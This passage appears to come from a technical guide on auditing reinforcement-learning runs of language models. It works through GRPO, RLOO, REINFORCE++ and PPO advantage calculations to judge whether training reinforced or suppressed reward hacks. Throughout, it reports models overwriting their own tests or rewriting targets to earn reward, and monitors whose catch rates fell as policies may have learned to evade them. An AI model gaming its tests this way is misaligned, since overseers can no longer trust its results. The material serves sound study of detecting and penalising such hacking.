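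The title overstates the result. Yang and colleagues point out that the average error is zero if we include the groups where all rollouts pass or all fail. The bias comes from looking only at mixed groups, which are the ones that contribute to the update.

The advantage of a very rare hack understates how unusual its reward was, even after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the pass rate is 1%, a pass is almost ten standard deviations above the true average, but its advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed 3.75.

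Error in the group mean doesn't affect whether training upweighted a particular hack, because the trainer used that same mean to compute the update. The error matters when an auditor generalizes from one group to what training usually does with such hacks. With pass/fail rewards, it can make the push too large, too small or zero, but it can't give a hack that passed a negative advantage. With partial scores, a hack can get a negative advantage even if it scores better than the policy's average. Suppose that average is 0.7 on the prompt. A hack that scores 0.8 is above it, but the example above gave the hack −0.84 because six of the other rollouts happened to score 1.0. The same hack might get a positive advantage in most groups, so the auditor should look at several groups for the prompt before saying that training tended to push it down.

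### Other baselines

Several algorithms closely related to GRPO change the baseline, the scaling or both. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group. Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), subtracts the mean of the whole group but does not divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. Its variant REINFORCE++-Baseline subtracts the group mean, then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

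The table applies these methods to three hacks, each in a group of eight. The values for the two batch methods are based on a batch whose rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which falls to 0.25 after subtracting each group's mean.

| Method | Hack at 0.8, six others at 1.0 and one at 0.6 | Hack at 1, seven others at 0 | Hack at 1, seven others at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.84 | +2.47 | 0 |
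| Dr. GRPO | −0.125 | +0.875 | 0 |
| RLOO | −0.14 | +1.00 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++-Baseline | −0.50 | +3.50 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.75 | +1.25 | +1.25 |

The first four methods always give a response's advantage the same sign. RLOO's advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by the constant factor that Lambert calculated. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that if the trainer then divides RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation, the factor cancels and the result is exactly GRPO's. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the practical difference between RLOO and GRPO as modest for groups of reasonable size.

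REINFORCE++ can give the hack's advantage a different sign than GRPO does because it compares the hack with rollouts for other prompts. The hack at 0.8 scored below its group's average but above the batch's, so REINFORCE++ upweights it. It also upweights the hack in the group where every rollout passed. Within one batch, the advantage depends only on the rollout's own reward and a KL divergence penalty, which the table leaves out. REINFORCE++ sums this penalty from each token to the end of the response, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. An auditor therefore needs the KL values as well as the rewards.

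Hu and colleagues argue that a separate baseline for each prompt makes reward hacking worse. In their experiment with a learned reward model, GRPO's training reward and KL divergence from the reference model rose faster than REINFORCE++'s, but the two scored almost the same on a chat benchmark (46.8 and 46.7), and GRPO averaged two points lower on mathematics and code. They take this as a sign of hacking, though a policy can also move away from its reference model for other reasons. The table gives some reason to expect the opposite once every rollout in a group passes, because REINFORCE++ still makes hacks more likely at that point.

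Removing the scaling can raise or lower an advantage, depending on the units of the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that a lone pass's advantage shrinks by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. In the coding environment, where passing is worth 3 points, the advantage of a lone hack among 16 rollouts falls from 3.75 to 2.81. If eight of the 16 pass, including the hack, its advantage rises from 0.97 to 1.5.

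More importantly, GRPO's scaling changes how much each group counts. Liu and colleagues criticize it for giving extra weight to questions where almost every rollout passes or almost every rollout fails. In the coding environment, the total push on passes in a group with one pass is 48% of that in a group with eight passes under GRPO, but only 23% under Dr. GRPO. If the policy hacks mostly on problems it can rarely solve, hacks will make up a larger part of the update under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. Thrampoulidis and colleagues express the difference in terms of the group's pass rate p̂. Both RLOO and GRPO move the policy towards the average pass and away from the average failure, but RLOO multiplies that direction by p̂(1 − p̂) and GRPO by the square root of p̂(1 − p̂).

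### When scaling reverses a comparison across groups

Although scaling cannot change the sign of one hack's advantage, it can change the sign of an average over hacks. The hack at 0.8 has an unscaled advantage of −0.125. If another hack in the same batch also scores 0.8, but three of the others in its group score 1.0 and four score 0, its unscaled advantage is +0.325. The two advantages average +0.10 without scaling. With GRPO's scaling, they become −0.84 and +0.63, and the average is −0.10. The rewards in the first group are close together, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the negative advantage much more than the positive one. An auditor who calculates unscaled advantages for a run that used scaling could therefore get the overall sign wrong.

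In *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, Gupta (2026) shows that the same effect can make the expected update push the policy away from the action with the higher average reward. In his model, the policy chooses between two actions. Applied to hacking, one action could be an honest solution that always earns 0.9, and the other a hack attempt that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Honest solutions earn more on average, so an update that followed the average reward would make hacking less likely.

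The result depends on whether the hack attempts in a group succeed independently. If they all rely on the same cached tool result, for example, they either all earn 1 or all earn 0. They earn 0.1 more than the honest solutions when they succeed and 0.9 less when they fail. Scaling removes this difference in size, so each success raises the probability of hacking as much as each failure lowers it. Because successes are four times as common, the expected update favours hacking.

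Gupta calculated the expected updates exactly. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, a positive number means that hacking becomes more likely:

| Group size | Scaled, independent outcomes | Scaled, shared outcomes | Unscaled, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

With 64 rollouts, the scaled update favours hacking only when the hack attempts all succeed or fail together. With 8 or 16 rollouts, it favours hacking even when their outcomes are independent. A group of eight contains about four hack attempts, and all four succeed 41% of the time. Their reward is then only 0.1 higher than that of the honest solutions, but scaling makes the update as large as it would be for a much wider gap. A group of 64 almost always includes some failed hack attempts, which lower the average reward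 for hacking.

In this model, the expected update equals the expected sum of the hack attempts' advantages divided by the group size. An auditor who adds up these scaled advantages over enough groups would therefore find the correct direction. An auditor who compares average rewards would instead conclude that training discouraged hacking, because hack attempts earn 0.8 on average and honest solutions earn 0.9.

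Shared outcomes also make the evidence noisier than one would expect from the number of rollouts. In the example, the update from one group has a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the shared case, and making the group larger doesn't reduce it. Only adding more groups reduces the noise, so an auditor should count such a group as one observation of whether the hack works, even if it contains 30 hack attempts.

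How often this happens in real runs is unknown, but Gupta showed that existing software can produce the sharing. Without training a language model, he ran 32 scripted rollouts through TVCache, a system that stores tool results for reuse during agent training. Sixteen of them called a tool whose output was supposed to alternate between 1 and 0. TVCache executed the tool once and returned its first result, 1, to all sixteen. Its designers assume that a tool always gives the same output for the same state and input, so by their standard this isn't a bug. An auditor can look for similar sharing by checking whether the tool results in a group came from separate executions, and whether the developer reused one grader verdict for several rollouts.

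## Deciding whether a penalty pushed a hack down

Developers who catch hacks during training usually give them lower rewards. This penalty pushes a hack down only if it takes the final reward below the baseline, which in GRPO depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group. An auditor therefore can't conclude that training discouraged the hacks just because a log records a penalty on most of them.

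Suppose a grader gives 1 for passing and −1 for failing, and the developer subtracts 1.5 from every hack it catches. In a group of eight with one caught hack and seven honest failures, the hack's reward is −0.5 and each failure's is −1. The mean is about −0.94, so the hack is above the mean despite the penalty and the negative reward. Its scaled advantage is +2.47, which is the largest possible in a group of eight and the same as it would have been without the penalty.

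In a second example, passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and the developer cuts the reward for caught hacks to 0.3. A group contains two caught hacks and six honest failures, so the mean is 0.075 and each hack is 0.225 above it. Without the penalty, each hack would have been 0.75 above the mean. The penalty reduces both this distance and the standard deviation by 70%, so each hack's scaled advantage is +1.62 with or without it. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty would make training reinforce the hacks less strongly, but it would still reinforce them.

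### Discounting, zeroing and reversing

Li and colleagues work out what a penalty does in a group whose passes are all hacks. Let c be the reward for a caught hack, and let a and b be the rewards for a pass and a failure, as before. If the developer catches every hack in the group, each hack's unscaled advantage is its original advantage multiplied by (c − b)/(a − b). Its sign therefore depends on whether c is above or below b.

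The table shows this for the coding environment, where a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. The group has four hacks and twelve honest failures.

| Reward given to each caught hack | Unscaled advantage | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no penalty) | +2.25 | +1.68 |
| 2.0 | +1.13 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 (the failure reward) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.56 | −1.68 |
| −2.5 (the reflected penalty) | −2.25 | −1.68 |
| −11.5 | −9.00 | −1.68 |

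Hacks are still upweighted if their reward is between the failure reward b and the pass reward a. If their reward equals b, all 16 rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. If it is below b, the hacks are downweighted. Li and colleagues call 2b − a the reflected penalty, because it is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. It exactly negates every advantage in the group, with or without scaling. With scaling, any reward below b does the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so −0.25 works as well as −2.5 in this group. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in one coding run by Li and colleagues.

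The middle of the table matters most for interpreting developers' claims. "We gave hacks no credit" usually means that a caught hack got the failure reward, which removes the push towards hacking in such a group but doesn't create a push against it. "We discounted hacks" can be an even weaker claim, because a discounted hack can keep a positive advantage. According to Li and colleagues, an anonymous 2026 submission called HackFree-GRPO also shows this. Its method scores every trajectory with a frozen detector, discounts or filters out the suspicious ones, and uses unscaled advantages. With scaling, the discount in the second row of the table has no effect.

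### Groups with correct solutions

Correct solutions raise the baseline, so a weak penalty can push a hack down when some of the other rollouts solve the task. If every hack in a group gets the same reward c, their advantages are negative exactly when c is below the average reward of the group's other rollouts. The auditor can check this directly from the log.

In the example with two hacks at 0.3, replacing one of the six failures with a correct solution lowers each hack's advantage from +1.62 to +0.29, and replacing two lowers it to −0.06. The same penalty can give hacks a negative advantage on problems the policy often solves but leave it positive on problems the policy almost never solves, where it may have the most to gain from hacking.

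This may explain a result that seems to contradict the table. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for caught hacks. Apart from a basic formatting reward, the grader gave 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so a caught hack still earned at least 0.25, more than an honest failure. Yet all three penalties kept hacking below 20% in a model that otherwise ended up hacking in over 96% of its responses, and larger penalties worked better.

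By the rule above, a penalty of 0.25 pushes hacks down only where more than 75% of the other rollouts are correct, and a penalty of 0.75 only where more than 25% are. Khalifa and colleagues' model could reach those levels, since it learned to solve about 78% of the problems honestly when they removed all hacks from the data used to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Their penalized runs also began with almost no hacking, so many groups probably contained enough correct solutions from early on. The same penalties might do much less on harder problems.

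The failure reward also behaves differently outside the pure case. If the group contains a correct solution, caught hacks and honest failures get the same negative advantage. If it contains malformed responses, which earn 0 in the coding environment, caught hacks can get a positive advantage. With four caught hacks and six honest failures at 0.5 and six malformed responses at 0, the mean is 0.31 and each caught hack has a scaled advantage of +0.75. The reflected penalty avoids this because it gives caught hacks −2.5, the lowest reward available, so none can be above the mean.

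Li and colleagues also derive a penalty that negates the hacks' advantages in any group with at least one rollout that is not a hack. The developer replaces b in the formula with the average reward of the rollouts that are not hacks. In a group with four hacks, four correct solutions and eight honest failures, that average is 1.5 and the penalized reward is −0.5. The developer has to find every hack in the group before calculating the average.

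### Why a huge penalty stops helping

Scaling limits how far a developer who catches only some of the hacks can make up for it with a much larger penalty. As the reward of one rollout in a group of K falls towards minus infinity, its advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K and the advantage of every other rollout approaches +1/√K. Li and colleagues call this saturation.

The worked example uses Countdown-Code, with a pass reward of 1.2 and a failure reward of 0.2. A group of eight contains four hacks and four honest failures, and the developer catches one of the hacks. The table extends the example to other penalties.

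| Reward of the caught hack | Caught hack | Each uncaught hack | Each honest failure | Sum over the four hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no penalty) | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +3.74 |
| 0.2 (the failure reward) | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 | +2.90 |
| −0.8 (the reflected penalty) | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 | +1.41 |
| −5.94 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 | −0.66 |
| Towards minus infinity | −2.47 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −1.41 |

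The uncaught hacks stay upweighted in every row. A mild penalty increases their advantages, because the group has fewer passes and each is further above the average. An extreme penalty shrinks their advantages but raises those of the honest failures, until the two are almost equal. If the three uncaught hacks were correct solutions, they would have the same advantages, so the update would hardly distinguish solving the problem from failing it. Catching all four hacks and giving each a reward of −0.8 would bring the sum of their advantages to −3.74, lower than any penalty on a single hack could bring it.

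The reward of −5.94 comes from inverse-propensity weighting, a standard way to correct for checking only a random sample. If the developer checks each pass with probability 0.28 and wants the average hack to earn −0.8, they have to divide the reduction of 2.0 by 0.28. This corrects the average reward but not the average scaled advantage. Averaged over all possible outcomes of checking the four hacks, their advantages sum to about +0.1, so the penalty only roughly cancels the push towards hacking. In a single pair of training runs, this method left hacking at 19.06% of rollouts with scaling and 0.82% without it.

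If every rollout in a group is a hack, no penalty can make the sum of their advantages negative. If the developer catches only some of the hacks, the others' advantages rise by as much in total as the caught ones' fall. If it catches all of them and gives them the same reward, every advantage is zero. The group must include at least one rollout that isn't a hack for the penalty to push the policy towards.

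### The same hacks with a different penalty

Li and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in training by changing only the value of c. They used two environments:

- In the coding environment, built from LeetCode problems, they trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each step used 16 prompts with 16 responses each. The runs started from the checkpoint where 24.2% of rollouts were hacks.
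- In Countdown-Code, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, using 32 prompts with 8 responses each per step. Besides rewriting the target, the model can cheat by changing the file that tests its answer. About a quarter of the rollouts were hacks at the start, mostly ones that changed the target.

Every run lasted 40 steps, and the hack rates below are averages over the last ten.

In the main comparison, Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step of the coding runs. When caught hacks got the failure reward of 0.5, the hack rate ended at 46.37%, not far below the 53.40% of a run with no penalty. When caught hacks got −2.5, it ended at 0.04%. The −2.5 run also produced more correct solutions (44.84% of rollouts against 39.88%) and used about half as many checks, because it soon had fewer passing rollouts to check. Each figure comes from one run, but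 the gap in hack rates between the two penalties is far larger than the differences between seeds in most of the paper's other comparisons. It also fits the theory, since with the failure reward, a low-pass group of hacks and failures contributes nothing to the update, while updates from the unchecked groups still upweight hacks.

Checking every pass did not make the two penalties equivalent:

| Reward for caught hacks, all passes checked | Hacks, seeds 1 to 3 | Hack attempts, seeds 1 to 3 |
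|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the failure reward) | 21.09%, 1.37%, 8.36% | 43.01%, 1.80%, 15.08% |
| −2.5 (the reflected penalty) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.12%, 0%, 0% |

With the failure reward, no hack earned more than an honest failure, but some hacking survived in all three seeds. A likely reason is that overwriting the tests didn't lower the policy's reward. A correct solution earned 3.5 with or without its own `run_tests`, and a wrong one earned 0.5 either way. If the policy is equally likely to solve the problem whether or not it overwrites the tests, both behaviors have the same average reward, and training doesn't consistently discourage the overwriting. The reflected penalty lowers the reward for overwriting whenever the solution is wrong. In the first seed, 16.29% of all rollouts were correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and these kept their positive advantages.

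The size of the benefit is uncertain because results vary so much between seeds. Li and colleagues tested the difference in hack attempts across the three seeds and got p = 0.242. They also compared the two targets in Countdown-Code, using one seed and inverse-propensity weighting without scaling. Hacking ended at 14.73% when the average caught hack earned the failure reward and at 0.82% when it earned the reflected penalty.

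### Penalties, screening and monitor errors

The failure reward appeared to work much better in an earlier experiment. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), the post that introduced the coding environment, the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, so the reward for a caught hack drops from 3.5 to 0.5. With a perfect monitor, the trained models hacked about 0% of the time, compared with 79% with no countermeasure. The starting model probably explains much of the difference from Li and colleagues' result. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses before training, so the penalty only had to keep hacking rare, whereas Li and colleagues began with a policy that already hacked in a quarter of its rollouts.

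Wong and colleagues compared the penalty with screening, which removes flagged rollouts before the update. A screened hack gets no advantage, while a hack cut to the failure reward gets a negative one whenever another rollout in its group passes. With the perfect monitor, screening left hacking at 0.9%, and attempts to overwrite the tests kept growing even though no successful hack entered the update. They suggest that correlated behavior sustained the hacking. Correct solutions that overwrite the tests are an obvious candidate, because screening leaves them in and GRPO upweights them.

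They also flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels to simulate accuracies of 90% and 70%, and tried two real monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. With the 90% monitor, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack and the average hack rate was 15%. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but no penalty run that used it learned to hack. The judge caught roughly 85–95% of hacks but also raised many false flags. Penalties based on its labels still gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

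Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty worked, and Wong and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and hacking. Accuracy did affect how well the models learned to code. At the same accuracy, penalties reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points more than screening did, probably because a penalty pushes a wrongly flagged solution down, whereas screening just leaves it out.

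Their analysis of the failed 90% run shows how training can strengthen hacking even when a penalty catches nearly all hacks. Nine in ten hacks received a reward of 0.5 and the tenth received 3.5, so hacks averaged 0.8, still more than the 0.5 for honest failures. In a group of 16 with nine caught hacks, one uncaught hack and six honest failures, the uncaught hack has an advantage of +3.75 and every other rollout has −0.25. The ten hacks' advantages sum to +1.5, even though nine of them are negative.

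Training pushed down 90% of the individual hacks in this group, but the group as a whole favours hacking over honest failure, which an auditor who only counted the signs of the advantages would miss. Wong and colleagues calculate that raising the penalty from 3.0 to 4.0 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1. In the example group, the hacks' advantages would then sum to −2.2.

Catch rates can also change during a run. Across the runs that learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start of training to the end. There were too few such runs to tell whether the policies had learned to evade the monitors. An auditor should still measure the catch rate at several points in the run, using labels that don't come from the developer's monitor.

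### Penalties based on a continuous score

Some developers scale the penalty with a suspicion score, which makes it harder to see whether the final reward fell below the baseline. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) find a direction in the model's activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the task properly. They score each rollout along this direction, standardize the scores within the group, and reduce the reward of rollouts with above-average scores. Although they call the method Advantage Modification, it changes the rewards before GRPO computes the advantages.

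For rollouts with a positive standardized score z, the additive version subtracts αz from the reward, and the multiplicative version multiplies the reward by 1 − α·s(z), where s is the logistic function. Because s(z) is between 0.5 and 1 for these rollouts, the multiplicative version keeps a positive reward positive when α = 1 but makes it negative when α = 2.

The grader uses the same reward values as the coding environment. Suppose half of a group are hacks that all get the same high score, and the other half are honest failures that all get the same low score. Each hack then has a z of about 1, and the formulas give the rewards below. The last column shows the hack rates measured after training for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

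| Version | Hack's reward when z = 1 | Compared with a failure at 0.5 | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.5 | above | 99.9% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | above | 64.8% |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | above | 84.0% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | below | 24.9% |

Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's success to its focus on rollouts with high rewards. The table suggests a simpler explanation for the sharp drop between α = 1 and α = 2, which is that only the stronger penalty takes a typical hack below an honest failure. The additive version fails this comparison, yet it reduced hacking considerably. Real groups are more varied than this one, and the additive version would pass the comparison for hacks with a z above 1.5.

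The method can also strengthen some hacks when they fill a group. Wu and Tang penalize only above-average scores because a bonus for low scores might teach the policy to suppress the signal. But lowering some rewards in a group still raises the advantages of the rest. If all 16 rollouts are hacks with varied scores, the ones with below-average scores keep the full reward of 3.5 and get positive advantages. This could help explain why 15–25% hacking remained in the four models they tested with the stronger version.

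### Raising the baseline instead

Another way to give a bad rollout a negative advantage is to leave its reward alone and raise the baseline. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that GRPO upweights failed rollouts that are less bad than the rest of their group, as it did with the hack that scored −0.5 beside seven failures at −1. Their baseline is the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0 and no scaling, the hack's advantage is −0.5 and each failure's is −1, so training pushes all eight rollouts down.

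This guarantees that no rollout with a reward below the threshold gets a positive advantage. It doesn't help with an uncaught hack, whose reward is as high as a correct solution's. Garg and colleagues developed the method for models that rate candidate answers to coding and mathematics problems. They report better performance outside the training domain, which is not evidence about hacking.

Even for caught hacks, the guarantee covers only each rollout's own term in the update. If the policy produces only hacks that score −0.5 and failures that score −1, the baseline always equals the threshold. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected update, so the hack still becomes more likely. Every hack in such a log could have a negative advantage while the policy was learning to hack more.

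## Scoring a hack under PPO, where the baseline is learned

GRPO compares a hack with other attempts at the same prompt. PPO instead trains a second model, the critic, which makes a new prediction of the response's reward at every token. Tokens in the same hack can therefore have large, tiny or negative advantages, so an auditor has to check the advantage at the tokens where the model decided to hack.

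The critic estimates the value function V(s), the average reward the current policy would earn from state s onward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If the grader gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, V(s) is the probability that the finished response will pass.

The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how the outlook changes when the policy adds token t:

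δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward at that token, which is usually zero until the last one, and V is zero once the response has ended. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, but Lambert notes that developers of language models usually set it to 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the TD errors into the estimate that PPO normally uses, generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

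Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on later TD errors. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the token's own TD error. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward still to come minus V(sₜ). With λ = 1, the expected update is correct however bad the critic is, but single updates are noisy. Lower values reduce the noise but bias the update if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues chose λ as a compromise between noise and bias when training simulated robots to walk.

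An auditor can compute the advantages backwards from the last token, using Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. The critic's predictions must be the ones the trainer used at that training step. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO refits the critic after each batch of rollouts to keep up with the changing policy, so a critic saved at the end of the run would give different advantages.

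### One hack, token by token

Suppose a rollout earns a final reward of 1 by overwriting the tests, with no discounting. The policy commits to the hack at a single token, with 50 tokens before it and 100 after it. The critic predicts 0.3 at every point before that token and 0.95 at every point after it.

| Token | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 before the deciding token | +0.70 | +0.05 | 0 |
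| 10 before | +0.70 | +0.39 | 0 |
| Deciding token | +0.70 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| 10 after | +0.05 | +0.0005 | 0 |
| Last token | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

At λ = 1, the deciding token gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each later token gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The tokens before the decision also get 0.7, so the drop after the deciding token shows where the policy decided to hack, but a large advantage alone doesn't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that at λ = 1 the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages equals the change in the critic's prediction, which is 0.65 here.

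At λ = 0, the deciding token has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, the last token has the remaining 0.05, and all the others have zero. At λ = 0.95, credit for the decision also reaches the tokens shortly before it, but fades within a few dozen tokens.

Outcome-only GRPO, which rewards only the finished response, gives every token in a response the same advantage. If this rollout were the only pass in a group of 16, every token would get +3.75, including the import statements. A single advantage can therefore describe the whole hack in a GRPO log, but not in a PPO log, where advantages vary by token. Averaging the PPO advantages doesn't solve this, because the average depends heavily on λ and response length. In the example, the average is 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.005 at λ = 0, although the deciding token gets about the same advantage in both. The auditor should report the advantages of the tokens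 where the policy committed to the hack, together with the value of λ.

### The same hack at a late checkpoint

Suppose the policy produces the same response much later in training, when the critic already predicts 0.95 before the decision. The reward is still 1, but at λ = 1 the deciding token's advantage is only 0.05. At λ = 0 the advantage is zero, because the decision no longer changes the critic's prediction.

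If honest attempts at this prompt always fail, the early prediction of 0.3 means the policy was hacking about 30% of the time, and the late prediction of 0.95 means it was hacking almost every time. By then, training has little left to reinforce, as in a GRPO group made up entirely of rewarded hacks, so a near-zero advantage late in a run may mean the policy learned the hack earlier. The auditor should therefore score hacks from earlier steps on the same or similar prompts, and test the first checkpoint in case the policy was hacking before reinforcement learning began.

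### When the critic is wrong

A wrong prediction from the critic, like an unrepresentative group mean in GRPO, can mislead an auditor about what training usually does with such hacks, but the advantage still measures the push the token got in that update. If the critic predicted 0.95 when the true chance of passing was 0.3, and the hack passed, the deciding token got an advantage of 0.05.

With λ below 1, critic error can reverse the sign of a token's advantage. Suppose the developer introduces a penalty partway through the run that cuts the reward for this hack from 1 to 0. The critic was trained only on the old rewards, so it still predicts 0.3 before the decision to hack and 0.95 after. At λ = 1, the deciding token gets an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, as the developer intended. At λ = 0, it gets 0.95 − 0.3 = +0.65, and the last token gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The update then makes the decision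 to hack more likely and the last token less likely.

Setting λ to 0.95 barely changes this in a long response. With 100 tokens after the decision, the last TD error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the deciding token's advantage, so that advantage is still +0.64. It stays positive until the critic learns about the penalty. An auditor who saw only the final rewards would wrongly conclude that training had made the hack less likely from the first penalized batch.

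Many recent experiments avoid this problem by setting λ = 1. Wang and colleagues do so for their PPO baseline, as does *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). With λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for passing, an unpenalized hack gets a negative advantage only if the critic predicts more than 1.

### Checking the critic by resampling

The auditor can estimate the true value at any point by having the policy finish the response many times from there. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on this idea. It works because a language model can restart from any point in a response if given the text so far. To check a deciding token, the auditor should:

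1. Cut the response just before the token, and make a second copy that includes it.
2. Sample many continuations of each copy from the checkpoint that produced the rollout.
3. Score the continuations with the training grader, including any penalties, and average the scores for each copy.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, which estimates the token's true advantage.
5. Label the continuations with the stronger check.

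If the model was using tools, the auditor also has to restore the sandbox, including its files, to its state at the cut. With 128 continuations and a true pass rate of 0.3, the standard error of the average is about 0.04. That is small enough to confirm a jump from 0.3 to 0.95, but a difference of 0.05 would be hard to tell from noise.

The labels in the last step are needed to interpret a near-zero advantage like the one at the late checkpoint:

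| Continuations from just before the decision | Likely reason for the near-zero advantage |
|---|---|
| About 95% pass, nearly all by hacking | The policy had already learned to hack on this prompt. |
| About 95% pass, nearly all with correct solutions | The policy can solve the problem, so hacking earns almost nothing extra. |
| About 30% pass | The critic's prediction was far too high, and an accurate one would have given the token about +0.7 at λ = 1. |

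### How accurate critics are

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same kind of resampling to test PPO's critics on mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The critics' estimates of the chance of success were often inaccurate, and their comparisons of alternative next steps were barely better than random guessing. Replacing the critics' predictions with resampled averages produced better models in less time. Measurements from 2026 gave similar results.

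Chen, Dong and colleagues (*Hista and Numca*, 2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its rollouts, and tested the critic at about 5,000 points in solutions to mathematics problems. On problems it hadn't trained on, the critic's predictions were off by 0.161 on average. The average reward for the prompt, which GRPO uses as its baseline, was off by 0.164. Part of both errors comes from the reference values, each estimated from only 20 continuations, but the critic's predictions were nearly identical to the prompt averages. If a critic behaves like this during a training run, PPO at λ = 1 gives every token of a hack about the same advantage, so the deciding token won't stand out.

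Liang and colleagues used 256 continuations per point and found that the error of PPO's critic generally grew over the course of a response. At the last point they measured, the mean squared error was about 0.15, or a typical error of almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Near the end, the critic still ranked a successful response above a failed one 78% of the time, but in the two most common types of reasoning step, changes in its predictions had almost no correlation with changes in the true value.

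Credit for a particular decision depends on those changes, and Wang and colleagues tested how often PPO's critic gets their direction right. They took eight responses to each of 64 training prompts and sampled 128 continuations at nine points in each response. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they tested and 45.91% at the last. In one response, a false claim about the solutions of an equation lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

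Many steps hardly affect the outcome, so some disagreement about direction is sampling noise. But in a separate comparison on a fixed policy, keeping only changes larger than one standard error barely raised a standard critic's accuracy, from 50.7% to 51.1%. A critic that Wang and colleagues designed to track these changes reached 53.9% on the same test. Liang and colleagues improved their critic more by giving it other attempts at the same prompt as input, labelled as successes or failures, which cut the error at the last point to about 0.05.

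The critic's prediction may also change too late, after the decision that matters. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments the critic's prediction didn't fall where an error occurred. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. In a hack, the prediction might similarly rise only when the model runs its fake tests and sees them pass. At λ = 0, the credit would then go to the tokens around the test run instead of the tokens that make up the fake tests.

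None of these experiments involved reward hacking. A function named `run_tests` is much easier to spot than a subtle mistake in algebra, so critics could be more accurate on some hacks than they were here. Until someone measures this, an auditor should resample a few hacks from the run before relying on its critic to locate the decision to hack.

### KL penalties inside the reward

PPO has traditionally included the KL penalty in the reward for each token. The reward at token t is then

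rₜ = −β log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

plus the grader's score at the last token. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. As Lambert explains, the trainer subtracts this penalty before it computes the advantages, and the critic learns to predict the reward that remains. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the loss instead, where it affects the update but not the advantages. Many developers of reasoning models now leave it out altogether.

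The penalty can be large at the token that decides whether the policy hacks, because a hack is often something the reference model would rarely do. Suppose the policy gives this token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.001. The logarithm of the ratio is 5.7, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.29. If the critic still predicts 0.3 before the decision and the later tokens have no penalty, the deciding token's advantage at λ = 1 falls from 0.70 to 0.41. With β = 0.15 the advantage would be −0.16, even though the grader gave the hack full reward.

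An auditor who computes advantages from the grader's scores alone would miss this. They need either the reward for each token after the penalty, or β and both models' log-probabilities to reconstruct it.

### Whitening

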